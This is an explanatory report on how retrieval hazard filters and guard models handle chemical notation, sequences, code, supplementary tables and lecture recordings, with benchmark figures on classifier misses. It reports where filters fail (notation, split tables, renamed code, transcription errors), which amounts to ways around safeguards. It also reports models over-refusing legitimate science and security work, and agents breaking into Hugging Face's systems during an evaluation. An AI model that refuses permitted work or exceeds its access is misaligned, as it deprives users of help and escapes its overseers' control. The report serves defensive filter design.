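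For the image test, experts sorted 105 chemicals into dangerous, safe and contested groups and paired them with varied images of their structures, some noisy. They wrote questions about each chemical, with correct answers for the safe questions and refusal criteria for the dangerous ones. To do well, a model has to recognise the chemical from the image, judge how hazardous it is, decide whether to answer, and get the chemistry right.

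Krishna and colleagues compare Nova 2.0 Lite with two older models, Nova Premier and Nova 1.0 Pro. Its accuracy was between theirs, and it handled dangerous questions more safely than Nova Premier. The accuracy score combines correct answers with correct refusals, so it doesn't show which step went wrong when a model failed. For example, a model that recognised no structures but refused every question would score perfectly on the dangerous ones.

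Amazon's previous report was more informative on refusals, though it had no test with structure images. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, report that Nova Premier directly answered 44 of the text prompts that experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer, a miss rate of 61%. For a filter too, the natural figures would be a miss rate for dangerous structures and a separate false-positive rate for safe ones.

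Even those figures would describe the model's answers, not a filter's decisions about documents. The test is still relevant to filters because it checks whether a model can get information from a drawing that a text classifier would never see.

### One compound, many written forms

Aspirin shows how many ways there are to write a single compound.

| Form | Aspirin |
|---|---|
| Common names | aspirin, acetylsalicylic acid |
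| Systematic name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid |
| Molecular formula | C9H8O4 |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` |
| SMILES, starting from another atom | `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C9H8O4/c1-6(10)13-8-5-3-2-4-7(8)9(11)12/h2-5H,1H3,(H,11,12)` |
| CAS registry number | 50-78-2 |

*Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that common chemical names follow no standard rules. Systematic names follow International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) rules, which build a name from a parent structure and numbered side groups. A molecular formula gives only the number of atoms of each element, so different compounds can share one. Theobromine, found in chocolate, and theophylline, an asthma drug, are both C7H8N4O2.

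SMILES is a line notation, meaning it describes a structure in a single line of text. The writer follows the bonds from atom to atom and records each atom as a letter. In the table, C is carbon, O is oxygen and an equals sign is a double bond. Parentheses enclose a branch, lower-case letters belong to an aromatic ring, and the two 1s mark the atoms that close the ring. Hydrogen atoms are usually left out. The writer can start at any atom and take the branches in any order, so most molecules have many valid SMILES strings.

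InChI avoids this by giving each molecule one standard string, with layers for the formula, the connections and the hydrogen atoms. Chemists also exchange structures as files that list every atom and bond, or as drawings in which lines are bonds and unlabelled corners are carbon atoms.

DNA is written with the letters A, C, G and T, and proteins with 20 letters, one for each standard amino acid. A DNA string can run to thousands of letters without a space. Different DNA strings can encode the same protein because most amino acids have more than one three-letter DNA code.

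### Why a prose classifier learns little from notation

The two SMILES strings for aspirin describe the same molecule, but a language model may receive them as quite different token sequences. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) notes that tokenisation can also cut a string at points that don't correspond to parts of the molecule. Names have a similar problem. In *ChemSafetyBench*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that several models' tokenisers cut chemical names into pieces averaging only four to six characters, and they suspect that this loses chemical meaning.

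Training does little to teach a classifier to read chemical or genetic notation. If its hazardous examples are papers, the surrounding prose usually reveals the subject, so the classifier can label them correctly while ignoring the notation. It will then do badly on a page where the structure is the main clue, even though it does well on papers that name the compound.

Models' general knowledge of chemistry used to be weak as well. Han and colleagues asked about ten models of the time yes-or-no questions about the hazards and permitted uses of about 1,700 chemicals. Even GPT-4o did little better than guessing, though it improved when the team gave it web search and had it reason step by step.

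### Current models can read much of it

Newer models read chemical notation far better than earlier ones, which scored near zero at turning SMILES strings into systematic names, according to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI's o3-mini named about 33% of one set of molecules correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and about 80% at the higher ones.

In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) then tested reading chemical formats separately from writing them. They asked GPT-5 to convert 9,201 molecules newly added to PubChem, a public chemical database, between formats without tools. One format, which they designed, is a plain list of atoms and bonds. It is easy to write, so errors in writing it mostly come from misreading the input.

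| Conversion by GPT-5 | Correct |
|---|---|
| SMILES to list of atoms and bonds | 92.3% |
| Systematic name to list of atoms and bonds | 71.0% |
| Systematic name to SMILES | 43.7% |
| SMILES to systematic name | 43.5% |

GPT-5 could therefore work out the exact structure from most SMILES strings, although it often failed to write the structure in another standard form. The test used fairly small molecules and left out some complications, such as three-dimensional arrangement. But GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. A text classifier that can't interpret SMILES probably leaves a real gap when it screens documents for a model like GPT-5.

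Sequences appear to be harder for language models. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had six models write protein and gene sequences. After alignment with the correct answers, the models' average match was at most 8.5% for proteins and 21.5% for genes, even though the team had already removed long gene sequences because models struggled with them. But these tests measure how well models write sequences rather than interpret them, and an agent with sequence-analysis software doesn't need to interpret the letters unaided.

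### Safety classifiers on scientific requests

*SOSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of safety classifiers on chemical and genetic notation. It contains 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields, generated from terms in official hazard lists and from synonyms and formulas in databases such as PubChem. GPT-4.1 classified 28% of the requests as naming the hazard in plain language, 62% as using domain terms, formulas or codes, and 10% as needing specialist knowledge to understand.

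To choose a judge for the benchmark, the team compared several classifiers' labels with human labels on models' replies to these requests. The accuracy, F1 and correlation reported for each classifier are consistent with a sample of 641 harmful and 489 harmless replies. The recall and false-positive rates below follow from those counts.

| Classifier | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
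| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.08 | 4% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 0.51 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama Guard | 0.86 | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-5 with detailed instructions | 0.88 | 98% | 31% |

Here too, the two models have similar F1 scores but very different miss rates, 20% for Llama Guard and 2% for GPT-5. Llama Guard's result may overstate its performance, because Llama Guard 3 helped select the requests and the team used Llama Guard's labels to choose the replies.

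These figures show that some guard models judge technical science poorly, but they don't isolate the effect of notation. Jiang and colleagues don't report the classifiers' results separately for plain names and formulas, and they didn't study retrieval. No published study appears to have measured how often a retrieval hazard filter misses a document because the important detail is in notation.

### Converting notation to a standard form

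A filter can detect chemical notation, convert it to one standard form and compare the result with known hazards, without having to learn chemistry from examples.

Chemical and genetic notation is often easy to detect. An InChI string begins with "InChI=", a CAS number has a fixed pattern with a check digit, and long runs of A, C, G and T are rare in prose. SMILES is harder to spot because short strings can look like abbreviations, so a program has to check whether a candidate describes a valid molecule. For a drawing, a model must first convert the image into a structure.

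Ordinary chemistry software can do most of the conversion. To mark GPT-5's answers, Runcie and colleagues used OPSIN to turn systematic names into SMILES and RDKit to rewrite every SMILES string in one canonical form, which makes both strings for aspirin identical. Such software is a better choice for this step than a language model, since GPT-5 converted fewer than half of the names correctly. Common names have to be looked up in a database instead. The safety agent in *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) uses PubChem, which can find a compound by common name, synonym, systematic name, formula or SMILES.

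The simplest comparison is an exact match with a list. *ChemCrow* (2023) introduced a chemistry agent with a tool that checks a compound's CAS number against international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. The agent runs this check when someone requests a synthesis and stops if it finds a match. The same check could run on every compound in a retrieved document. It would produce few false matches, and converting names and notations first would let it catch a listed compound in any form the software can handle.

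An exact match misses everything that isn't on the list, however similar it is. Theobromine differs from caffeine by one small group of atoms, so a list containing only caffeine would not catch it. Chemists deal with this by comparing fingerprints, lists of the small structural features in each molecule. The usual measure is the Tanimoto similarity:

similarity = shared features / (features in A + features in B − shared features)

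If one molecule has 24 features, another has 20 and they share 16, the similarity is 16 / 28, or 0.57. Identical fingerprints score 1. A filter would flag compounds that score above a chosen threshold.

In *MolSafeEval*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a comparison helps. Their system uses RDKit to analyse a molecule, finds the most similar entries in a collection of 83,925 compounds with safety information, and gives them to a language model, which judges the risk. For each test, they removed from the collection all molecules with the same core structures as the test molecules, so an exact match would have found nothing.

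With this help, DeepSeek-V3 was right about 80% of the time on average across eight kinds of toxicity, compared with 62% without it. 3MTox, a specialised toxicity predictor, averaged 79%. This is good evidence that similarity can help identify hazards that no list contains, although about one judgement in five was still wrong. Xu and colleagues built the system to assess molecules designed by AI and tested it on compounds supplied in a clean format. In a real document, detecting and converting the structures would add further errors.

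The choice of reference collection matters as much as the method. About half of the compounds in this collection are included because European regulators class them as hazardous under the standard system for warning labels. Under that system, caffeine counts as harmful if swallowed, so a filter that used the whole collection would flag pages about coffee. A filter for weapons knowledge needs a much narrower list.

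Sequence comparison works in a similar way. Standard programs search for stretches that resemble known sequences, and companies that make DNA to order already use such searches to screen their customers' requests. Comparing the encoded proteins as well finds relationships that a comparison of DNA letters can miss. False positives are a problem here too, because a dangerous microbe shares many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. (Data files with large numbers of sequences raise further problems of format and size.)

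### What a structure does not reveal

A chemical structure identifies a compound but doesn't explain how to make or use it. The same structure can appear in a safety data sheet, a medical study or a set of hazardous instructions. A filter that blocked every page containing it would exclude material that poison centres, regulators and chemistry students need.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) rates the danger of a scientific reply with two separate scores, one for how usable its instructions are and one for how much it adds to what is easily available. The usability checklist covers required materials and conditions, the steps of a procedure and ways to confirm success. A structure on its own supplies almost none of this. Experts agreed more closely on the two scores (0.81 and 0.77) than on a single overall rating of harm (0.57). In the same study, research agents that search for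 information scored 32.3% higher on average for harm than standard models.

*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assess the hazard of a molecule separately from the purpose of a request. Its dataset contains harmful and legitimate requests about 618 hazardous molecules, along with ordinary chemistry tasks. One small classifier detects whether the molecule is hazardous, and another detects whether the request seeks a practical procedure. After training, the chemistry model Omni-Mol refused only 1% of the legitimate requests about hazardous molecules. But it also refused 16% of ordinary tasks when given text alone and 11% when it also received the molecular structure, whereas it had refused none of them before training.

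A retrieval hazard filter could make the same separation by looking for a procedure in the document instead of a purpose in the request. Before the text classifier scores a passage, the filter could replace each recognised structure or sequence with a plain description, such as the compound's name and the list it appears on. The classifier would then receive the hazard and the method together, in the kind of prose it was trained on. A page with a listed compound could pass if it contained no procedure, but would get a high score if it did.

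How strict such a filter should be is partly a policy question. Zhu and colleagues assume that a model should answer whenever the information is available on public websites or in public datasets. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 93% of their biology questions and 8% of their chemistry questions, and GPT-5.2 refused 13% and 1%. They suspect that some models refuse too readily when a question names a virus or toxin. Their standard can't guide a filter for web searches, though, because nearly everything such a filter screens is already public.

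## Code, tables, supplementary files and encoded text

A research article can be harmless while an attached spreadsheet, archive or code repository contains details that someone could use to cause harm. For example, the article might report that one of 400 tested conditions worked best but list the conditions only in a supplementary table. A retrieval hazard filter that scores only the article would miss that table. Even if the filter receives the attachment, a classifier trained on prose may miss the hazard because tables and programs contain few sentences.

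### Which parts of a publication reach the model

According to Anthropic's documentation, its web fetch tool accepts only text and PDF files and returns an error for other types. Claude can fetch a supplement if the article links to it. The table applies these rules to the parts of a typical publication. The last column is inference and assumes a filter that scores text, one file at a time.

| Part | What Claude gets | What the filter can score |
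|---|---|---|
| Article as a web page | The text | The same text |
| Supplement as a PDF | The text and page images | The text only |
| Table or program in a plain text file | Probably the file's full text, up to any token limit | The same text, but with hardly any prose |
| Excel workbook or ZIP archive | An error message | Nothing |
| Code repository | The page it opens, often a file list with a short description | That page, but no other file until Claude opens it |

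The workbook and the archive cause no gap here because the model can't read them either. That changes if the user uploads the workbook or the developer adds a tool that downloads and unpacks files. An agent that runs its own programs could then print one column of a workbook into its context, and a filter that checks only downloaded web pages would never receive it, so the filter has to check every tool's output.

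### Why a blocklist would pass a table of numbers

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist passes any document with fewer than two listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this rule on supplementary tables, but it would probably let many of them through.

Suppose a similar blocklist covered cheese-making, and a paper on Camembert came with a spreadsheet. The paper mentions rennet, rind and *Penicillium camemberti*, so it goes to the classifier. The spreadsheet has 400 rows of numbers under the headings "Smp", "T", "RH", "d" and "Scr" (sample, temperature, relative humidity, days and score). It contains no listed term, so it passes without further review, even though it is the file that shows a cheesemaker which conditions worked.

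Requiring only one term wouldn't help, since the spreadsheet has none. Adding "T" and "RH" to the list would flag the spreadsheet, but also a large share of all scientific tables. The developer could send every table straight to the classifier, but a classifier trained on papers would still have only abbreviations and numbers to judge.

A better solution is to give the classifier the context the reader has. The filter could score the rows together with the article's title, the sentences that refer to the table and any definitions of the column headings. This resembles scoring a figure with its caption, except that the parts are in separate files and the model may open them at different times, so the filter would need a record of what is already in the model's context.

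### One program for attackers and defenders

Code raises a further problem because the same file can help both attackers and defenders. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides work on a software flaw into three stages. A security analysis explains the flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal program or input that demonstrates it, for instance by crashing the software. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve something harmful, such as running commands on someone else's server.

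A defender can run a proof of concept before and after installing a patch to check that the patch works, and an attacker can use the same file as the starting point for an exploit. A classifier can't determine from the code who will run it or whether they have permission.

It can, however, estimate how much work is left for an attacker. Saebo and colleagues had three security researchers rate proofs of concept from 1 (only shows that an attacker can reach the flaw) to 4 (achieves the attack directly or with trivial changes). Two raters gave the same score in 52.5% of comparisons, and in 82.4% they agreed on whether the program belonged in the safer or riskier half of the scale. A hazard classifier trained on such labels would also learn from the disagreements.

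The team then asked two models to write working exploits, with and without a finished proof of concept in their workspace. Supplying the proof of concept is close to what happens when an agent retrieves one.

| Rating of the program | Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without and with it | MiMo V2.6 Pro, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 14 and 17 | 11 and 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 and 26 | 21 and 26 |

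On nine of the twelve tasks at level 1, neither model succeeded even with the program. DeepSeek's gain of three tasks at level 3 could be chance, but the gains at level 4 are large, and both models needed far fewer tokens at levels 3 and 4. A filter could therefore let most crash demonstrations through and concentrate on programs that give an attacker real control. Saebo and colleagues point out that public repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so the filter can't rely on labels to tell the two apart. A filter can achieve less when the model is stronger, since MiMo solved 21 of the 27 level-4 tasks with no program to copy.

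### How much models rely on names and comments

Changing the names of functions and variables doesn't change how a program runs, but the names often show a reader what the program is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a Minesweeper program, and the model recognised the game. When they replaced the names with meaningless ones, the model described line by line how the program updated a grid and never identified the game.

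Across a whole set of such programs, GPT-4o's summary scores fell from 87.3 to 58.7 points out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On short programs from coding competitions, GPT-4o lost only about three points. Those programs already use mostly one-letter names, and their structure shows what they do.

Replacing meaningful names in code can make a model miss true matches without making it accept false ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, asked models whether a description matched a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini recognised 76.5% of the true matches when the code kept its original names and 59.5% when they were replaced with neutral placeholders. It rejected every false match in both cases. A hazard classifier does a similar job when it compares a file with what it has learned about dangerous subjects.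 Neither study used malicious code, and newer models may depend less on names than the models tested.

A classifier trained on prose probably depends even more on a repository's comments, file names and description, because they are the only parts that resemble its training text. It could flag a well-documented defensive tool for its alarming vocabulary and pass a researcher's undocumented script with variables called "x1" and "tmp".

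As with figures, a developer could have a strong model describe the program in words and score the description. That description may be wrong. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) finds that unsuitable names can lead models to confident but incorrect readings, and warns that a confident explanation is not enough evidence that code is safe.

### Measured recall on code

Guard models do badly on code even when they are also given the user's request. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard, tested several of them on insecure code, first with only the users' requests and then with the replies as well.

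| Guard | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Request | 21.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Request | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| LLM Guard | Request | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| LLM Guard | Request and reply | 29.7% | 2.5% |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail | Request | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail | Request and reply | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | Either | 0% | 0% |

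The small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing them. Bedrock's recall and false-positive rate both more than doubled when it also received the reply.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested a guard on generated code without showing it the request behind the code. Seven language models had written programs for ordinary developer requests, and some of the programs connected to known scam websites. NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 flagged at most 0.7% of any model's scam-linked programs, even though its instructions listed using scam sites as a category. The programs were normal apart from the web address, so the guard would have needed a list of scam sites to recognise them. A hazard filter has the same difficulty when the dangerous part of a program is a single value.

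General language models can do much better. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with five prompt styles and several sampling settings. Recall was below 50% in only 1.6% of configurations, but precision was below 50% in 51% of them. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in eight of its ten configurations. Qwen3 Coder's F1 ranged from 0 to 1 with the same prompt style, depending only on how much randomness the team allowed.

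The test had 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones, so a model that found all 10 could still have a true recall of about 70%. Malicious files were also far more common in the test than in the Python package index, which Ryan and colleagues estimate has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, a model that catches everything and has 50% precision in the test would have about 11% precision.

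Some of the models' training data may have included these packages. *MalTotal* (2026) tested for this in its own detection system, which still performed strongly on packages released after its model's training data ended. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain all of the success.

Even a perfect detector of malicious packages would catch only some of the code that a hazard filter needs to catch. Malicious packages harm the person who installs them, for example by stealing passwords. A hazard filter also has to catch code that works as described and helps its user harm others, such as a simulation of a dangerous process, which might contain no suspicious operations.

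### How Anthropic's cyber classifiers treat code

Anthropic's description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 divides cyber work into four categories by use. Developing or modifying malware is prohibited. Exploit development is "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are meant to block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users. Scanning public systems is "low-risk dual use", and patching known flaws and reverse engineering malware are benign.

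An analyst who reverse engineers malware and a criminal who modifies it can both need the same file in the model's context. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who does the work and with what authorisation, and a retrieval filter can't determine either from a downloaded file. If it judged only the file, it would either obstruct the analyst or help the criminal.

The classifiers also block some harmless requests on purpose, as what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering as benign but warns on its help page that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Security professionals can apply for verified access in three tiers. Defense Access covers malware analysis, Red Team Access adds exploit development for authorised tests, and Specialized Access extends to critical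 infrastructure. A retrieval filter could use the same tiers and let a verified defender's model read exploit code that it withholds from other users.

Strict screening that doesn't make such distinctions can leave defenders without help. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. They also report that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation in July 2026. Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models.

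### Splitting tables and long files

Splitting a long file into chunks for the classifier can separate a table's header from its rows. If a table has 5,000 rows of 20 tokens each and the filter uses 500-token chunks, the table fills about 200 chunks. Only the first contains the column headings, and the other 199 contain only numbers. Repeating a 50-token header in every chunk fixes this but takes up a tenth of the space.

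Larger chunks keep more context together, but a dangerous passage makes up a smaller share of each one. A passage of 300 tokens is 60% of a 500-token chunk but less than 4% of an 8,192-token chunk, the limit of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier. If the classifier reacts to the general subject of the text, the passage may hardly affect the score. Ryan and colleagues found a related effect in code, where models had more trouble identifying the suspicious parts of longer packages.

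Smaller chunks have their own cost if one high score is enough to block the whole file. With a false-positive rate of f per chunk, and assuming independent errors, the chance of blocking a harmless file of n chunks is:

chance of a false block = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper takes about 125,000 tokens. If f, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless chunk, is 1%, the filter would wrongly block such a paper 15% of the time with 8,192-token chunks and 92% of the time with 500-token chunks. Errors within one paper tend to occur together, so the real figures would be lower, but long files would still be wrongly blocked most often.

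Some systems also trim files before they enter the model's context. For example, one version of Anthropic's fetch tool lets Claude write a program that keeps only the relevant part of a page. Scoring both the full page and the trimmed part would be safer than scoring either alone, because a filter that scores only the full page might miss a hazardous passage diluted by the surrounding text, and one that scores only the trimmed part might receive table rows without their header.

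### Scoring tokens instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a way to filter text without choosing a chunk size to classify. Its classifier scores each token using the text on both sides, so it can distinguish the medical sense of "virus" from the computer security sense. The filter removes only the tokens that score above the threshold.

The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and applied the method to training data. At the same recall, removing tokens preserved more knowledge of ordinary biology than removing whole documents. It also suppressed medical knowledge more strongly. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering made learning from medical text over 7,000 times less compute-efficient, compared with about 30 times for document filtering.

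One version of the method left medical tokens readable but prevented the model from learning to predict them. This would not help in retrieval, where the problem is that the model can read the text. The other version replaced the tokens with a placeholder, and a search tool could do the same with a fetched page. A false positive would then remove a paragraph instead of the whole paper, so the developer could set a lower threshold. Training such a classifier may not require labels for every token, because classifiers trained on document labels made only slightly worse filters.

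Nobody appears to have tested this on retrieved pages, and there are reasons to expect weaker results. A strong model might infer a missing value from the surrounding text. Tables would also remain difficult. The study created its training labels by marking clearly medical tokens and then extending the label to related neighbours, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". A number fifty rows below its header has no such neighbour, so the filter would still need to repeat the header.

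### Encoded text

Files may also contain encoded text, usually for ordinary technical reasons. This text matters if the model can understand it, either directly or with its tools. A filter should therefore normalise content, converting everything into the form the model will understand, before the classifier scores it. If the filter can't normalise part of a file, it should hold that part back and let the rest through.

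## Recorded lectures and other audio and video

A recorded lecture can contain as much technical detail as a paper, but the detail is spread over speech, slides and demonstrations. A text classifier needs a transcript, which normally covers only the speech. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a guard model that takes sound and video directly. The benefit of such a guard depends on how the lecture reaches the main model.

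### From recording to context

Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only text and PDF files, so Claude can read a recorded lecture only as a transcript that someone has already published. A text filter can score everything Claude gets. Neither Claude nor the filter receives the slides unless the page links to them as a PDF and Claude opens it.

A developer can also run automatic speech recognition on a recording and give the model the transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as supported inputs for that model and audio and video as unsupported, so a developer would have to transcribe a lecture first and could add still frames as images. The model described in OpenAI's *gpt-audio* accepts recordings but not images or video, so it would get the speech without the slides.

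Google's Gemini models can process a whole video. According to Google's documentation, a developer can include a public YouTube video's URL in a request, and by default the model receives one frame per second and the audio. A filter that scores only text would receive only the link, unless the developer made a separate transcript for it.

| Route | What the model gets | What a text filter can miss |
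|---|---|---|
| Published transcript | The text | Nothing that the model has |
| Speech recognition | The text, with errors | Misheard terms that the model can guess from context |
| Audio given directly | The sound | All the speech, or misheard terms if it has its own transcript |
| Video given directly | The sound and sampled frames | The same, plus slides and demonstrations |

Gemini's tool for opening links is more limited. Google's *URL context* lists YouTube videos, other video files and audio files as unsupported, and describes a moderation check on each address. One developer's test, *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, still got a success message for a YouTube link in March 2026. The result used 1,288 to 1,570 tokens, enough for only about 15 seconds of video, so the tool probably returned text from the page rather than the video itself.

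In September, Doshi and Lučić (2026) announced in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* that some Gemini models can now choose which parts of a video to load. The model might read the transcript first, then load frames from the moment the speaker mentions a slide, at whatever frame rate and resolution it needs. *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube* (Southern, 2026) reports that the same system will power a feature on YouTube's video pages. Nobody knows which parts the model will load, so a developer would have to screen the whole video in advance, and only Google could screen each part as the model requests it.

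### Words that speech recognition gets wrong

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which works like the character error rate for OCR but counts words.

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading speech recognisers on recent recordings, mostly from YouTube. For technical subjects, it also measured the error rate on names and specialist terms alone. The table compares the lowest error rate of any system with that of Whisper Large v3, a free model from OpenAI.

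| Speech | Lowest error rate | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|
| English, Indian accent | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| English, Scottish accent | 23.7% | 27.2% |
| English, biotechnology terms only | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| English, AI terms only | 22.5% | 28.5% |
| Vietnamese | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 37.1% | 69.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 51.3% | 91.9% |

No single system was best in every row, so a developer who relies on one recogniser will do worse than the middle column in some rows. Error rates are lower on older benchmarks. On FLEURS, which consists of people reading sentences aloud, the best system had an error rate of 7.8% in Egyptian Arabic. Tu and colleagues preferred spontaneous conversation and excluded scripted speech, so a well-rehearsed lecture may be easier to transcribe than the recordings they tested. Still, even the best transcript of a lecture in Moroccan Arabic would probably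 be poor, and the classifier might also be weaker in Arabic than in English.

A speech recogniser can have a low overall error rate and still lose the words that matter most to a hazard filter. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a recogniser had a word error rate of 3.8% on synthetic speech but kept only 65.5% of the specialist terms. *PAREDA* (2026) examined research discussions among speakers with various accents. The average error rate was 45.8% across 54 technical terms and 7.6% across 46 grammatical words. The 45.8% average gives each term equal weight, however often it was used. Counted by use, the recogniser got 35 of 117 technical words wrong, or 30%.

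Correcting a transcript can make this worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a draft without the audio, the share of the specialist terms that appeared in the transcript fell from 69.0% to 66.1%, and the word error rate more than doubled. With the audio, the share was 69.3%. The clips differed slightly between conditions, so the small changes in terms are uncertain, but the increase in word error rate is clear. A filter should score the raw transcript as well as any corrected version.

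If a lecturer says two terms from the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist once each and the speech recogniser gets 30% of terms wrong, the transcript has a 49% chance of containing both, as the blocklist's two-term rule requires. If the lecturer says each term three times, the chance rises to 95%, assuming independent errors. That assumption is less plausible for speech than for scans, because a recogniser that doesn't know a term may get it wrong every time, whereas a stain spoils only one copy of a printed word.

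A list of expected terms can help speech recognition software transcribe technical lectures. In *Stan* (2026), which describes an assistant for a thermodynamics course, Whisper often misrecognised terms such as "fugacity" but did much better when given a list of them. In one lecture, 6.4% of Whisper's transcript segments also contained text that was not in the audio. After further fixes, the rate across 39 lectures was 0.02%.

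The developer of a hazard filter could take such a list from the filter's blocklist. Using it might recover missed terms, but the recogniser might also insert listed terms that nobody said, which would cause false positives. *Do Slides Help?* (2025), a study of conference talks, separately counts the specialist words that a transcript misses and those it wrongly includes. A developer would need both counts to judge whether the list helped.

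### How GuardReasoner-Omni works

GuardReasoner-Omni works without a transcript. Zhu and colleagues built versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that accepts text, images, audio and video. They call it the first guard to reason across all four kinds of input, although *OmniGuard* (2025) had already made a similar claim.

In the first stage of training, the model learned from 181,000 samples, each with a chain of reasoning and a verdict. Larger models wrote the reasoning after receiving the correct labels. A judge model then looked for errors and omissions, and the team discarded samples that still failed its checks after three attempts.

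The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on borderline cases. To find them, the team had the model answer each training sample eight times and kept those it got right only some of the time. An answer in the wrong format earned nothing. For other answers, the reward was:

reward = accuracy − length penalty

The accuracy score is 1 if the model judges both the user's request and the reply correctly, and 0.5 if it gets only one right. Only fully correct answers longer than 250 tokens are penalized, so the model isn't discouraged from reasoning at length about cases it gets wrong. A fully correct answer of 500 tokens earns about 0.70. This stage shortened the average answer from about 280 tokens to 177 and raised the larger version's F1 by about one point.

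The table gives average F1 scores for judging requests and other inputs, weighted by the size of each test set. Qwen3-Omni is a general model that Zhu and colleagues used as a guard.

| Model | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.8 | 38.8 | 52.7 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | 84.3 | – | – | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80.0 | 76.1 | 69.0 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | 76.9 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 83.6 |
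| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82.0 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 |

GuardReasoner-Omni has the highest averages for images, video and audio, but is slightly behind the best text guard on text. This matters when deciding whether one model should cover every format.

### What the video and audio tests contain

The averages combine very different kinds of harm. The third column of the next table gives the best F1 the team reports for any other model.

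| Test set | Content | Best other model | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | Surveillance footage of crimes and accidents | 85.0 | 89.9 |
| XD-Violence | Violent scenes | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| FVC | Users' videos, verified or debunked | 63.5 | 69.1 |
| SafeSora | Text paired with AI-generated videos | 51.2 | 57.9 |
| VA-SafetyBench, video | Text paired with videos | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests with audio | 99.8 | 100.0 |
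| Jailbreak-AudioBench | Harmful spoken requests | 99.8 | 99.95 |
| Nemotron | Mixed requests with audio | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| MuTox | Toxic speech in many languages | 35.2 | 45.4 |
| VA-SafetyBench, audio | Text paired with audio | 94.9 | 98.5 |

GuardReasoner-Omni had an advantage on half of the test sets, because UCF-Crime, XD-Violence, SafeSora, MuTox and Jailbreak-AudioBench also supplied some of its training data. Its perfect score on AdvBench means little, because all the requests in that set are harmful and a guard that flagged everything would get the same score. SafeWatch, a specialised video guard with only accuracy figures published, did better on some video. It classified 79.8% of the FVC videos correctly, compared with 57.4% for GuardReasoner-Omni.

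None of these sets consists of technical lectures. A lecture, like a technical paper or figure, can contain hazardous detail without looking violent or revealing a harmful aim. Zhu and colleagues mention a related case, where a tutorial on assembling a dangerous device looks harmful as a sequence although no single frame does. They don't report a separate score for such videos.

They also argue that transcription discards tone, urgency and background sounds. Those cues may help detect threats or abuse, but they matter much less in a lecture, where the hazardous content is in the words and slides. The team did not test any text guard on transcripts of the audio, so the paper has no direct comparison of the two approaches.

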